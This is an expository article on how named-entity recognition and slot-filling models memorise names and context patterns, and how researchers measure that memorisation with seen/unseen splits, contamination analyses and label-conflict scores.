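# How named-entity and slot-filling models memorise names and context patterns, and how this is measured

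## What these models do and what it means for them to memorise

Named-entity recognition (NER) is the task of finding the names in a text and giving each a type, such as person, place or organisation. Slot filling, a similar task in dialogue systems, is finding the words in a user's request that fill the fields the system needs, such as the departure city of a flight. In either task, a model can label a word correctly by working out from the sentence what it must refer to, or by repeating a label that the same word or phrasing had in its training data. The usual test scores do not show which of these the model did.

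Researchers mostly treat both tasks as sequence labelling. The model, a sequence labeller, gives every word one tag: B- for the word that begins a name, I- for any further word inside it, and O for words outside all names. Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder (2003), in *Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task*, described a competition whose Reuters news data still serve as a standard test of English NER. Here is their sample sentence with its tags (their own files used a variant, with B- only where two names of the same type touch):

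| U.N. | official | Ekeus | heads | for | Baghdad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-ORG | O | B-PER | O | O | B-LOC |

For slot filling, Liu and Lane (2016), in *Joint Online Spoken Language Understanding and Language Modeling with Recurrent Neural Networks*, give a request from ATIS, a collection of recordings of people booking flights:

| show | flights | from | Seattle | to | San | Diego | tomorrow |
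|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O | O | O | B-fromloc | O | B-toloc | I-toloc | B-depart_date |

The I- tag on "Diego" attaches it to "San", so that a program reading off the tags finds one destination and not two.

NER and slot-filling models benefit from memorising different things. Seattle is nearly always a place, so an NER model that has stored the word will usually be right. In a flight request, Seattle can be the origin or the destination, and a stored label for the city would often be wrong. The words "from" and "to" show which it is, so it is more useful for a slot-filling model to store the phrasing.

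### From lookup table to language model

A lookup table works purely by memorisation. Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder built one as the baseline for their competition. It marked a phrase as a name only if the phrase had a single entity type in the training data, and where phrases overlapped it chose the longest. Such a table cannot find a name it does not list, and it does not use the rest of the sentence.

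The BiLSTM-CRF was the standard neural sequence labeller before 2018. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) processes a sentence one word at a time and carries forward a vector, a list of numbers, that summarises the words so far. Lample, Ballesteros and colleagues (2016), in *Neural Architectures for Named Entity Recognition*, ran one LSTM from left to right and another from right to left, then joined the two vectors at each word. From the joined vector the network computes a score for every possible tag of that word. A conditional random field (CRF) then scores whole sequences of tags, so that the choice for one word can depend on its neighbour's. For a sentence of n words, a candidate sequence of tags y gets the total

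$$\text{score}(y)=\sum_{t=1}^{n}E_t(y_t)+\sum_{t=0}^{n}T(y_t\to y_{t+1})$$

Here E is the network's score for a tag at word t, and T is a learned score for moving from one tag to the next, including from a start marker before the first word and to an end marker after the last. For instance, an inside-person tag cannot follow a begin-place tag, and training can push the score for that step very low. The model outputs the tag sequence with the highest total score.

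The network's inputs matter as much for memorising. Lample and colleagues gave each word one vector from a table, which they trained beforehand on a large body of unannotated text, and a second vector computed from the word's letters. The table can store facts about individual words, while the letter-based vector captures prefixes and endings. To keep the model from relying too much on either vector, they used dropout, which blanks out random parts of the input during training, and found it crucial to good results on new text.

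BERT, a model from Google, replaced much of this machinery. It was already trained to fill in hidden words in a large amount of text. For NER, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, added a simple classification layer and trained the whole model further on tagged sentences, which is called fine-tuning. BERT splits words into pieces, and the classifier receives the vector of each word's first piece. That vector already mixes the word with its surroundings. Agarwal, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretability Analysis for Named Entity Recognition to Understand System Predictions*, point out that this mixing makes it hard to tell which part of the input led to the output.

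A large language model can repeat the sentence with the names marked instead of assigning tags. One format puts each name in brackets with its type, as in "[U.N. ORG] official [Ekeus PER] heads for [Baghdad LOC]". An early version of this approach, *GPT-NER* (Wang and colleagues, 2023), prompted GPT-3 separately for each type of name because descriptions and examples of all the types would not fit into one prompt. In *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition*, Zhan, Wang and Huang (2026) fine-tuned eight open models of roughly 3 to 9 billion parameters. The best of them on the CoNLL-2003 data, LLaMA3.1-8B, scored 93.85, compared with 91.70 for a BERT tagger.

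When the models had to give the character position of each name instead of bracketing it, their average score on the same data fell from 93.59 to 61.62. A language model's poor score may therefore reflect trouble counting characters and have little to do with how well it recognises names.

### How a prediction counts as right

Those scores are F1, which combines two simpler measures. Suppose a text contains ten mentions, a mention being one occurrence of a name with its boundaries and type. A model marks eight, and six of the eight match a true mention exactly. Precision, the share of predicted mentions that are right, is 6/8, or 75%. Recall, the share of true mentions found, is 6/10, or 60%. F1 is their harmonic mean:

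$$F_1=\frac{2\times 0.75\times 0.60}{0.75+0.60}\approx 0.67$$

Papers usually print this as 67. Partial matches get no credit, so a model that marks "Diego" where the text has "San Diego" has made one wrong prediction and missed one true mention. Agarwal and colleagues instead score word by word, with tags that do not separate B- from I-, so their figures are not comparable with scores on exact mentions.

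F1 also does not measure how a system reaches its answers. The 2003 lookup baseline scored 59.61 on English without using context, and each of its correct answers counted as much as one that required some understanding of the sentence.

### Four routes to "person"

Agarwal and colleagues use the sentence "Nicholas Romanov abdicated the throne in 1917" to ask what information a model might use to choose a tag. There are at least four possibilities, and all of them lead to the same tag.

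The training data may have contained "Nicholas Romanov" labelled as a person, in which case the model can label the name from memory alone. Memorising only "Nicholas" would work nearly as well, since it is a common first name.

A model may also be able to recognise a name from its form alone. In *A Rigorous Study on Named Entity Recognition*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2020) use the term "name regularity" for form shared by names of one type, such as a first name plus a surname, or a final "Street" in the names of places. Romanov has the "-ov" ending of many Slavic surnames, so a model could label it a person's name without having seen it in training. The same ending would mislead the model into labelling the city of Saratov as a person.

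A model can also infer the type from the words around the name, in two ways that are harder to tell apart. It may have memorised a context pattern, which is wording that goes with one type. If the training sentences often had a person's name before "abdicated", a model could store that association as it might store a name, without connecting it to what abdicating means. Or the model may use the constraint that the context puts on the type. Only a person can abdicate a throne, so the type is clear whatever the name is. Agarwal and colleagues give "My name is X" and "The CEO of X resigned" as other constraining contexts.

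A model that has stored a pattern and one that responds to the constraint give the same output on the original sentence, but they can differ when it is reworded. A model that has only stored "abdicated" gets no help from "Nicholas Romanov gave up the crown", while one that responds to the constraint should still answer "person", whatever the shape of the name. Agarwal and colleagues do not list the stored pattern as a separate route, but their counts show how much a model could gain from one. In the CoNLL-2003 test set, 32.37% of organisations occur in sentences with sports scores, such as "France 0 Italy 1". In MUC-6, an older set of news texts, 35.08% of the people in the test data follow a title such as "Mr.", compared with 2.59% in CoNLL-2003. A pattern that improves a model's score on one collection may therefore be almost useless on another.

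In 1993, David McDonald drew the main distinction, between internal evidence, which lies in the name itself, and external evidence, which comes from the context. A model can memorise either kind, storing a context phrase as readily as a name. It can also generalise from internal evidence, because regularities in names carry over to names absent from the training data.

A model may have learned about a name in pretraining even if the name counts as unseen. A test mention is seen if its exact string occurs as a name in the training data, and unseen otherwise. By "training data" researchers normally mean the tagged sentences, but a model's word vectors come from far more text. Agarwal and colleagues describe an older experiment in which vectors trained only on the small tagged dataset put "france" closest to words such as "persuade" and "blackstock". After training on Wikipedia and Reuters text,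 the closest words were Austria, Belgium, Germany and Italy. With the second set of vectors, a model that learns from the tagged data that France is a place also learns, in effect, that Belgium is one.

### When memorising is a fault

Memorising names is often reasonable. Many names almost always have the same type, so storing them is efficient and accurate. Many sentences also leave the type open. Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues (2021), in *Context-aware Adversarial Training for Name Regularity Bias in Named Entity Recognition*, give the example "James won the league", where only the name can show whether the winner is a person or a club. Lin and colleagues make the same point with a tweet that calls *La La Land* great. Someone who has never heard of it cannot tell from the tweet that it is a film.

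People do not do much better at identifying a name's type from context alone. Agarwal and colleagues took 200 CoNLL-2003 sentences on which a BiLSTM with access only to the context had failed, hid the word to be labelled and asked annotators for its type. The majority answer was right in 47 cases and wrong in 111, and there was no majority in the other 42. Because the sentences were chosen from the model's failures, these figures do not show how well people do on sentences in general. On 20 sentences where the model had succeeded, people were right on 17. Still, it is unreasonable to fault a model for using the name in sentences where people cannot identify the type without it.

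Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, make this more exact by distinguishing a cue's necessity from its sufficiency. Necessity is the probability that the correct label would change if the cue were different and the rest of the sentence stayed the same. Sufficiency is the probability that adding the cue to an example with another label would produce the label in question. In "X won the league" the name has high necessity, since replacing James with Arsenal changes the correct label. In "My name is X" it has almost none. Joshi and colleagues, who worked on other language tasks, argue that a model should depend on a necessary cue, and that the fault lies in ignoring the other cues that are also needed. For NER, this means that a model may rely heavily on the name unless the context indicates a different label.

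A name or pattern used past that point is a shortcut: a cue that predicts the label in the training data but fails when the data change. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, notes that researchers often refer to such cues without formally defining them. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, sort the rules a model might learn by where they work. An overfitted rule works only on the training examples. A shortcut also works on new examples of the same kind, but fails on data that differ systematically. Their example is an image classifier that recognises cows by the grass they stand on and fails when a cow appears on a beach.

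On this account, a model that relies on shortcuts can still score well on an ordinary test set. The CoNLL-2003 English training data are Reuters stories from August 1996, and the test data are Reuters stories from that December, with many of the same names. A model can therefore label many test names correctly by recalling them from training. Some of what it memorises is also specific to the collection. For example, "Philadelphia" in CoNLL-2003 is usually a sports team and therefore an organisation, which is a poor guide to what the word means elsewhere.

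A model takes a harmful shortcut when it relies on a name despite contrary context. In "Obama is located in far southwestern Fukui Prefecture", a sentence from Ghaddar and colleagues, the context shows that Obama is a place, so a model that answers "person" has let the name override it. One such error is weak evidence, since the sentence comes from Wikipedia and the model might handle Wikipedia prose badly. Ghaddar and colleagues therefore added control sentences from the same source that use the same names in a sense that is easy to tag, such as Obama the president. They also used only names that are single capitalised words, so that finding the boundaries would be easy. If a model does well on the controls and badly on the misleading sentences, reliance on the name is by far the most likely cause.

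A fall in score after someone swaps names at random is weaker evidence of memorisation, because some of the altered sentences won't contain enough information to label the name. For example, if a meaningless string replaces "James" in "James won the league", a model can't tell whether the string names a person or a team.

The test for context patterns instead puts ordinary names in wording that resembles a familiar pattern but means something else. A model that has learned the format of football results might tag the cities in "Temperatures at noon: Oslo 4, Bergen 2" as teams. But new wording can also cause errors for other reasons. Joshi and colleagues tested whether RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT, judged that one sentence followed from another merely because the two shared most of their words. On pairs that shared most of their words but where one sentence did not follow from the other,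 the model scored 56.2% on a purpose-built test set and 93.6% on examples from the same collection as its training data. The purpose-built set was full of constructions that are rare in the training data, so unfamiliar grammar, rather than reliance on shared words, may have caused some of the errors.

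## Scores on names seen and not seen in training

The simplest test for memorised names divides the test mentions into seen and unseen ones and scores each group separately. Suppose a test set has 100 mentions, 70 of them seen, and a model finds 95% of the seen mentions and 70% of the unseen ones. On average it finds 66.5 + 21 = 87.5 of the 100, a recall of 87.5%. If only 20 of the 100 mentions are seen, the same model finds 19 + 56 = 75. As a formula,

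$$R = c\,R_{\text{seen}} + (1-c)\,R_{\text{unseen}}$$

where c is the mention coverage, the share of test mentions that are seen. Coverage depends on how the makers of a dataset collected and divided their texts, so an overall score is a poor guide to how a model will do on texts with more new names.

The evidence of memorising is the gap between scores on seen and unseen names, which is 25 points in this example. A high score on seen names alone does not show that a model has memorised them.

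### News, weblogs and tweets

Augenstein, Derczynski and Bontcheva (2017), in *Generalisation in Named Entity Recognition*, measured this gap on 19 English test sets, from news stories to tweets. Their three systems are older than the BiLSTM-CRF. Stanford NER and CRFSuite are CRFs that use hand-designed features, such as a word's neighbours, capitals and ending. SENNA is an early neural network that starts from pretrained word vectors. They trained each system separately on each collection and counted only people, places and organisations. Here is Stanford NER's recall on six of the test sets:

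| Test set | Share of mentions unseen | Recall, seen | Recall, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL-2003 news | 49.6% | 94.1% | 79.1% |
| OntoNotes news | 45.4% | 94.0% | 65.8% |
| ACE news | 45.3% | 69.8% | 25.3% |
| ACE broadcast news | 55.6% | 67.8% | 10.1% |
| ACE weblogs | 85.3% | 77.7% | 12.8% |
| Ritter tweets | 74.6% | 79.6% | 19.5% |

On average over all 19 sets, F1 was lower on unseen names than on seen names by 35.7 points for Stanford NER and 29.4 points for CRFSuite. Most of the loss was in recall. CRFSuite's recall fell from 67.2% to 37.3%, and its precision from 89.6% to 74.4%. Even the lower precision figure is too high, because these scores cover only true mentions and leave out false alarms on ordinary words. The published gap for SENNA is smaller, at 21.8 points, but it is unreliable because on several test sets the scores printed for SENNA on unseen names are identical to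 Stanford NER's on seen names.

The share of unseen names only partly explains the scores in the table. CoNLL-2003 and ACE news have similar shares, yet Stanford NER found 79% of the unseen names in CoNLL-2003 and only 25% in ACE news. The CoNLL-2003 training data contain about 20,000 names and the ACE news data about 2,600. Stanford NER's developers had also tuned its features on CoNLL-2003.

Small training sets also explain part of the low scores on tweets. Augenstein and colleagues cut every training set to the size of the smallest, which has 321 names. Stanford NER then scored 51.3 and 42.7 on two collections of tweets, compared with 41.3 on OntoNotes news and 39.4 on ACE news. But names also recur less on Twitter. The names in OntoNotes news cover 57.3% of the mentions in ACE news, while no Twitter collection in the study covers more than 16.2% of another.

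The study also included a lookup table much like the baseline in the 2003 competition. The figures only loosely support Augenstein and colleagues' conclusion that the table's score consistently predicts how well the real systems do. On OntoNotes broadcast news, the lookup table scored 23.6 and Stanford NER 85.8. On ACE broadcast conversations, the lookup table did better, at 38.8, and Stanford NER much worse, at 54.8. Across the 19 test sets, the correlation between the two scores is about 0.58, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relation. The share of words that belong to names correlates with Stanford NER's score about as well, at 0.57.

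They also tested the systems outside their training domain, training them on OntoNotes news and running them on the other collections. Stanford NER's average F1 on seen names fell from 83.8 to 54.4, while on unseen names it rose from 48.1 to 50.6. The gap nearly closed, mainly because the system did so much worse on seen names. Some of that fall has little to do with memory, because the collections follow different rules about what counts as an organisation, so a label learned from one can be wrong in another. Capitalisation also matters. In ACE broadcast news, all the names are in lower case, and Stanford NER, trained on names with capitals, scored zero.

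### What pretraining adds

Newer models get more help from pretraining. *Contextualized Embeddings in Named-Entity Recognition* (Taillé, Guigue and Gallinari, 2020) examines which mentions benefit, dividing test mentions into three groups. An exact match has the same string and type as a training mention. A partial match shares at least one word, other than words like "of" and "the", with a training mention of the same type. All other mentions are new. If the training data contain "Bill Clinton" as a person, "Hillary Clinton" is a partial match and "Ekeus" is new.

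In CoNLL-2003, 52% of test mentions are exact matches, 20% partial and 28% new. Exact matches make up 82% of places but only 14% of people. For a harder test, the study used OntoNotes and WNUT (a 2017 collection of tweets and online comments), with their entity types converted to those of CoNLL-2003. Exact matches with the CoNLL-2003 training data make up 42% of mentions in OntoNotes and 7% in WNUT.

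The models were BiLSTM-CRFs with different input vectors. One set of vectors came from ELMo, a language model that gives each word a vector depending on the whole sentence. For comparison, Taillé and colleagues also used ELMo's letter-based word vectors alone, which are the same in every sentence. Both versions include what ELMo learned about spelling, so the difference between them shows what pretrained context adds. These are the F1 scores after training on CoNLL-2003:

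| Test data | ELMo vectors | Exact match | Partial match | New | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL-2003 | without context | 95.8 | 87.2 | 83.5 | 90.7 |
| CoNLL-2003 | with context | 95.9 | 89.2 | 85.8 | 91.8 |
| OntoNotes | without context | 93.6 | 76.8 | 66.1 | 80.5 |
| OntoNotes | with context | 94.3 | 79.2 | 72.4 | 83.4 |
| WNUT | without context | 52.3 | 50.8 | 32.6 | 37.6 |
| WNUT | with context | 55.8 | 52.7 | 36.5 | 41.0 |

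On CoNLL-2003, pretrained context raised the overall score from 90.7 to 91.8, a relative gain of only 1.2%, because half the mentions are exact matches, on which the model already scored almost 96. On OntoNotes, context added 0.7 points for exact matches and 6.3 for new mentions. The largest relative gain in the study, 13%, was on WNUT, where the best score rose from 37.6 without pretrained context to 42.4 with it. The higher score came from a simpler model with no BiLSTM.

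That simpler model helps separate two sources of context. ELMo learned about context from a very large body of unannotated text, whereas the BiLSTM learned about it only from the tagged news stories. On CoNLL-2003, adding the BiLSTM to context-free vectors raised F1 on new mentions from 68.6 to 83.5. On WNUT, adding it to ELMo's full vectors lowered the overall score slightly, from 42.4 to 41.0. This drop is not much larger than the variation between training runs, but it would be expected if the BiLSTM had learned some context patterns peculiar to news.

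Pretrained models can still do much worse on text from a new domain. *How different is different?* (2025) reports that F1 fell 63 points when fine-tuning on OntoNotes was followed by testing on CEREC, a collection of emails with shared labels. New names may explain only part of the drop, since emails also differ from OntoNotes in wording and layout.

### Why precision is harder to split

Recall is easy to divide between seen and unseen names, because every true mention belongs to one group or the other. Precision is harder to divide because it also depends on false positives, which match no true mention. If a model marks "Charlie" in "Checkpoint Charlie" as a person, it is unclear whether the error should lower its precision on seen names or on unseen ones.

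In *TMR*, Tu and Lignos (2021) avoid the problem by measuring only recall. Their metric, Tough Mentions Recall, gives separate figures for several kinds of difficult mention, including two kinds of unseen mention. Suppose the training data contain "Newcastle is a city in the UK", with both names labelled as places, and the test sentence is about "John Brown, the Newcastle star from the UK". "UK" is seen. "John Brown" is an Unseen-Tokens mention because the string never occurs as a name in training. "Newcastle" is an Unseen-Type mention because the string occurs as a name in training, but never with the type it has here, where it means the club. Studies that ignore the type would count this "Newcastle" as seen, so their seen group includes some names for which the type memorised from training is wrong.

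Five models were tested on a corrected version of CoNLL-2003, where 46.1% of the mentions are Unseen-Tokens and 1.5% are Unseen-Type. A fine-tuned BERT model found 92.4% of all mentions, 88.0% of the Unseen-Tokens mentions and 85.3% of the Unseen-Type mentions. These figures imply that it found about 96% of seen mentions, about 8 points more than for Unseen-Tokens. Flair, a tagger based on a character-level language model, did better overall (93.7%) and on Unseen-Tokens (90.3%), but worse on Unseen-Type (78.5%). There are only 85 Unseen-Type mentions, so BERT found only about six more of them than Flair did.

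BERT's recall on unseen mentions of either kind was 80.0% in the English OntoNotes data, 83.0% in Spanish news and 86.7% in Dutch news. Its recall on all mentions was between 5 and 10 points higher in each case.

Recall alone is not enough to compare models, because a model can raise its recall by marking more words as names. On the corrected CoNLL-2003 data, BERT had higher recall than an LSTM tagger with letter-based inputs (92.4% against 91.9%) but lower precision (91.0% against 92.1%) and a slightly lower F1.

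### How much seen names raise the usual scores

Babl, Hennen and colleagues (2025), in *Random Splitting Negatively Impacts NER Evaluation*, use the split to estimate how far seen names inflate F1. They call a test name contaminated if the same string, with the same capitalisation and type, also occurs in the training data, and clean otherwise. "Newcastle" the club would therefore be clean. They also call a whole sample (a sentence or document) partially contaminated if at least one of its names occurs on the other side of the split, and fully contaminated if all of them do.

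They found contamination in all seven datasets they examined and attribute it to the usual practice of splitting a collection at random. They assume that several of the datasets, including CoNLL-2003, were split this way. CoNLL-2003 is in fact split by date, yet about half of its test mentions are still seen in training, so splitting by date does not remove the overlap either.

To get an F1 score for clean names, they combine recall on the clean names with precision on the whole test set:

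$$F_1^{\text{clean}}=\frac{2\,P_{\text{all}}\,R_{\text{clean}}}{P_{\text{all}}+R_{\text{clean}}},\qquad \Delta F_1=F_1-F_1^{\text{clean}}$$

Precision on unseen names depends on how predictions of seen names are counted. For example, a model might mark Alice, Bob and Charlie as people in the sentence "Alice and Bob meet at Checkpoint Charlie", when only Alice occurs in the training data. Charlie is wrong because it is part of a place name, so ordinary precision is 2/3. If only unseen names count as correct answers, Alice becomes an error even though the model labelled her correctly, and precision drops to 1/3. If Alice is also removed from the predictions, one of the two remaining predictions is right, and precision is 1/2.

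Removing the contaminated names in this way would be more exact, but Babl and colleagues use the ordinary precision of 2/3 so that other researchers don't have to filter their models' output. This makes the gap between the scores for all names and clean names look smaller. In the example, recall is perfect for both groups, so both have an F1 of 0.80. With a precision of 1/2, the clean score would be 0.67. But this stricter score is also biased, because it counts every false alarm against the clean names, including any caused by a resemblance to a seen name. The change in recall is easier to interpret than either version of F1.

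They trained three kinds of model on the full training sets of five datasets. The results below are for ITER, a tagger built on DeBERTa, which is a successor to BERT:

| Dataset | Recall, all | Recall, clean | F1, all | F1, clean | Gap in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE05 (news, conversation, web) | 89.7 | 76.9 | 89.5 | 82.7 | 6.8 |
| CoNLL04 (news) | 91.4 | 87.4 | 91.2 | 89.2 | 2.0 |
| GENIA (biomedical abstracts) | 80.0 | 73.1 | 80.8 | 77.2 | 3.7 |
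| NYT (news) | 94.5 | 72.7 | 94.5 | 82.1 | 12.4 |
| SciERC (scientific abstracts) | 71.3 | 67.4 | 69.2 | 67.4 | 1.9 |

The gap in F1 is about half the gap in recall because F1 combines recall with precision, and precision does not change. Across the three models, the F1 gap ranges from 1.6 points on SciERC to 14.9 on NYT, the latter for ASP, a model based on Google's T5. The amount of contamination alone does not determine the gap. By the paper's count, contamination is 83% in CoNLL04 and 70% in ACE05, yet all three models had a much smaller gap on CoNLL04.

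In the main experiment, Babl and colleagues varied the contamination directly. For each dataset, they drew training sets in which 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the samples shared a name with the test set. They made five random draws at each of the eleven levels, keeping the number of samples and the test set fixed. This gave 55 training sets per dataset and, with five datasets and three models, 825 trained models. One of the models, ASP, failed to learn properly on GENIA.

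The correlation between the contamination rate and the gap in F1 was 0.57. Some correlation was bound to appear. More contamination in training means higher mention coverage in the test set, and by the formula at the start of this section,

$$R-R_{\text{unseen}}=c\,(R_{\text{seen}}-R_{\text{unseen}})$$

A model with the earlier recall figures of 95% on seen names and 70% on unseen names has a gap between overall and unseen recall of 5 points at 20% coverage and 17.5 points at 70% coverage, even though it behaves identically in both cases. The 0.57 therefore confirms that contamination distorts the score, but is weak evidence that contamination makes a model rely more on memory.

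Contamination had a correlation of 0.52 with F1 on contaminated names (those in both the training and test sets) and 0.18 with F1 on clean ones. Most of the benefit went to the contaminated names, as one would expect if the models were storing names. But the correlation with the clean score was positive, so there is no sign that learning the shared names made the models worse at unseen ones. When each model was analysed separately, the correlation with the clean score was statistically significant only for DiffusionNER, which is based on BERT.

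Babl and colleagues point out a confound in their design. A sample with many names is more likely to share a name with the test set, so the more contaminated training sets also contain more names in total. Models trained on them therefore had more labelled examples to learn from, which could by itself improve scores on both groups.

### Splitting a dataset so that names do not leak

They remedy this by dividing the data so that documents sharing many names usually end up in the same set. They treat each document as a point in a network and weight the link between two documents by the number of names they share, so two stories that both mention Idaho and Boise get a link of weight 2. A minimum-cut algorithm then searches for a split into training, development and test sets of roughly the required sizes that cuts as little total link weight as possible.

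The splitting algorithm removed all contamination from ACE05, SciERC, GENIA and ADE, a collection of medical case reports, and reduced it in the other datasets. However, the algorithm ignores types, and at first it left some types in ACE05 and GENIA with fewer than 20 examples in a set. Babl and colleagues had to change the proportions of the split to correct this. Because scores on a new split are not comparable with published ones, the researchers suggest also reporting the clean score on the old test sets.

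Another difficulty, which the researchers do not discuss, is that documents that share names tend to share a subject. A split that keeps these documents together therefore probably also makes the test set differ from the training set in topic. If a model then scores lower, unfamiliar subjects and wording may be partly responsible. The researchers checked the new splits for leakage and numbers of examples, but did not train models on them.

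### Other differences between seen and unseen names

Unseen names often differ from seen ones in type. In the corrected CoNLL-2003 test set, Tu and Lignos count 85.3% of people as unseen but only 17.9% of places, and their figures put people at about half of the unseen mentions and 8% of the seen ones. Comparing scores on the two groups therefore partly compares people with places. Good recall on unseen people also does not show that a model used the context, because it may have relied on regular patterns within the names.

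The mentions counted as seen in training can include pronouns and common nouns as well as names. Taillé, Guigue and colleagues (2021), in *Separating Retention from Extraction in the Evaluation of End-to-end Relation Extraction*, found that 82% of ACE05 test mentions are seen, but the repeated strings include words such as "it", "which" and "people". Giving each string its most frequent training label scored only 59.2 on the seen mentions of ACE05, compared with 86.0 on those of CoNLL04, where most mentions are proper names. PURE, a BERT-based model, scored 90.5 on the seen mentions of ACE05 and 80.0 on the unseen ones. That gap is hard to attribute to memorised names, because so many of the seen mentions are words that could refer to almost anything.

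Unseen names also tend to be rare, and they may be harder for reasons unrelated to training. *Padārtha* (Sarkar, Ray and colleagues, 2026) reports scores on Sanskrit verses chosen because they contain rare names. MuRIL, a BERT-style model fine-tuned on the training verses, found 80.6% of seen names and 24.0% of unseen ones. Gemini 3 Flash, which was not fine-tuned and got only five worked examples with each prompt, found 86.3% of seen names and 67.2% of unseen ones. Memory of the training verses can hardly explain most of Gemini's 19-point gap, though the prompt examples may have contained some of the seen names. Part of MuRIL's much larger gap is probably also due to the unseen names being harder in themselves.

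A better comparison would test the same name both when it was seen in training and when it was not. Babl and colleagues' design would allow this because their test set stays fixed while the training sets change, so the same mention can be seen for one model and unseen for another. But their published results are averages over groups of names.

Exact matching also misses the overlap between names that share only some of their words. *What Do Biomedical NER and Entity Linking Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) compares the vocabularies of training and test data at several levels. In CellLink, a collection that marks cell types, the training and test data share 9.1% of their exact name strings but 27.9% of the words used in names. A model could therefore label many of the "unseen" names from words it had memorised.

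Names that count as unseen may still have appeared in the pretraining data, a kind of overlap that the 2021 study of ACE05 explicitly set aside. For large language models, that data may even have included the test sentences and their published labels, so Zhan and colleagues used other tests to check whether such models were recalling those labels.

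## Test names with conflicting labels, synonyms and new concepts

As the example of Newcastle showed, a name seen in training may have a different label in the test data. Suppose the training data contain "Washington" eight times as a place and twice as a person. Storing the label "place" would then help a model label the city correctly but make it more likely to mislabel the president. A model that relies on stored labels should therefore do worst on names whose test label conflicts with training, even worse than on new names, whereas a model that only has difficulty with unfamiliar names should do worst on the new ones.

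### Names that had another label in training

Fu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Generalization of Neural Models*, measure this agreement with an entity coverage rate. For a name e that occurs in the training data,

$$\rho(e)=\sum_{k}\frac{n^{\text{train}}_k(e)}{n^{\text{train}}(e)}\cdot\frac{n^{\text{test}}_k(e)}{n^{\text{test}}(e)}$$

where n counts all of the name's mentions and n with the subscript k counts those of type k. If the test set has Washington three times as a place and once as a person, the rate is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.65. If all four test mentions were people, it would be 0.2, and if all four were a sports team, 0. A new name also gets 0, but Fu and colleagues keep new names in a group of their own. The formula pools all test mentions of a name, so in the first case the one person gets the same 0.65 as the three cities.

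They trained ten BiLSTM-CRF models that differed in their input vectors. Here are the F1 scores of five of them on CoNLL-2003:

| Input vectors | Same label only (ρ = 1) | Mostly the same (0.5 to 1) | Half or less (0 to 0.5) | Other labels only (ρ = 0) | New name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | 79.9 | 87.0 | 78.8 | 69.7 | 77.6 |
| Letters and untrained word table | 94.1 | 94.5 | 74.3 | 47.8 | 78.9 |
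| Letters and pretrained word table | 98.3 | 95.9 | 80.3 | 59.7 | 89.7 |
| BERT | 97.7 | 95.2 | 86.7 | 77.8 | 92.4 |
| Flair and pretrained word table | 98.6 | 96.4 | 87.1 | 73.6 | 93.4 |

All ten models scored lowest on names that appeared in training only with other labels, 8 to 31 points lower than on new names.

The first two rows suggest that memorisation lowers scores on names with conflicting labels, though names with several types may also be harder whatever a model has memorised. Both models were tested on the same names. The second model has the same letter-based input as the first, plus a table of word vectors that starts from random values, so everything it learns in the table comes from the tagged sentences. Adding the table raised F1 by 14 points on names that always had the same label, hardly changed it on new names, and lowered it by 22 points on names with a conflicting label.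 The most likely explanation is that the second model stored the words' training labels in the table.

The pattern is weaker on WNUT-2016, a collection of tweets. BERT scored 34.7 on names that had only other labels in training and 41.9 on new names, and two of the ten models scored slightly higher on the conflicting names than on the new ones.

Annotation mistakes account for some of the effect on CoNLL-2003, since a name whose test label never occurs in training may be mislabelled. Fu and colleagues used low coverage to find such mistakes and corrected 65 test sentences and 14 training sentences. Four retrained models each gained about 0.8 points of overall F1. On this corrected version, Tu and Lignos found that BERT's recall differed by less than 3 points between new strings and strings known only with another type. The gap was far larger in their Spanish news data, where BERT found 84.6%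 of the new strings and 51.3% of those known only with another type, and Flair found 81.7% and 42.8%. The Spanish result is based on 64 mentions, in data that had not been corrected in this way.

More context helps with names like these. Fu, Liu and Neubig (2020), in *Interpretable Multi-dataset Evaluation for Named Entity Recognition*, score each mention by the share of its string's training occurrences that had the same label. A person called Washington gets 0.2 and the city 0.8. They then trained a BERT-based model on blocks of up to ten consecutive sentences instead of single sentences. F1 on web text from OntoNotes rose from 66.4 to 76.4, and in all five datasets they broke down by score, low-scoring mentions gained most. Some of the original errors may therefore have come from sentences that didn't make the entity type clear. But a neighbouring sentence can also give the name in full,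 which would help a model that relies on names. The lowest-scoring group also seems to include new names, so the gain is not specific to conflicting labels.

Name coverage does not fully explain how well a model transfers to another collection. In a separate experiment, Fu and colleagues trained one model on each of several sources, using equal amounts of text, and tested them on the OntoNotes web text. CoNLL-2003 covered the test names better than magazine articles did (an average rate of 0.37 against 0.15), but the model trained on it scored lower (17.5 against 21.8). Fu and colleagues attribute this to context, because the common two- and three-word phrases around names in the magazines were closer to those in the web text. However, the magazines and the web text are both parts of OntoNotes and follow the same annotation rules, which may explain the difference equally well.

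### Words used differently from training

*HardEval* (Bernier-Colborne and Langlais, 2020) applies the idea to single words, including words outside names. Its two groups are words that never occur in the training text and words whose correct label differs from their most common label in training. In "British Airways", for example, "British" should be labelled as part of an organisation, but CoNLL-2003 usually labels it "miscellaneous", the type that includes nationalities. The "and" in "Monopolies and Mergers Commission" also has an unusual label, since "and" is rarely part of a name. Such words make up 2.4% of the CoNLL-2003 test set and 34% of BERT's errors.

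On CoNLL-2003, BERT mislabelled 27% of the words with an unusual label and 6% of the new words. On OntoNotes, the error rates were 22% and 8%. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because more than half of the new words in CoNLL-2003 lie outside names, where BERT's error rate was only 3%. It is fairer to compare new words inside names with words that belong to a name of an unusual type. BERT mislabelled 9% of the former and 18% of the latter on CoNLL-2003, and 13% and 18% on OntoNotes. The error rate was still higher for unusual labels, but at most twice as high.

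Some of the errors also seem to come from inconsistent labels rather than from the model. The annotators marked the heading "EASTERN DIVISION" as a name all 16 times it occurs in the CoNLL-2003 training data, but did not mark "EASTERN CONFERENCE" as a name in any of its four occurrences in the test data. They also labelled "Santa Fe", short for a gold-mining company, as an organisation 16 times and as a place twice, though Bernier-Colborne and Langlais judge that it means the company every time.

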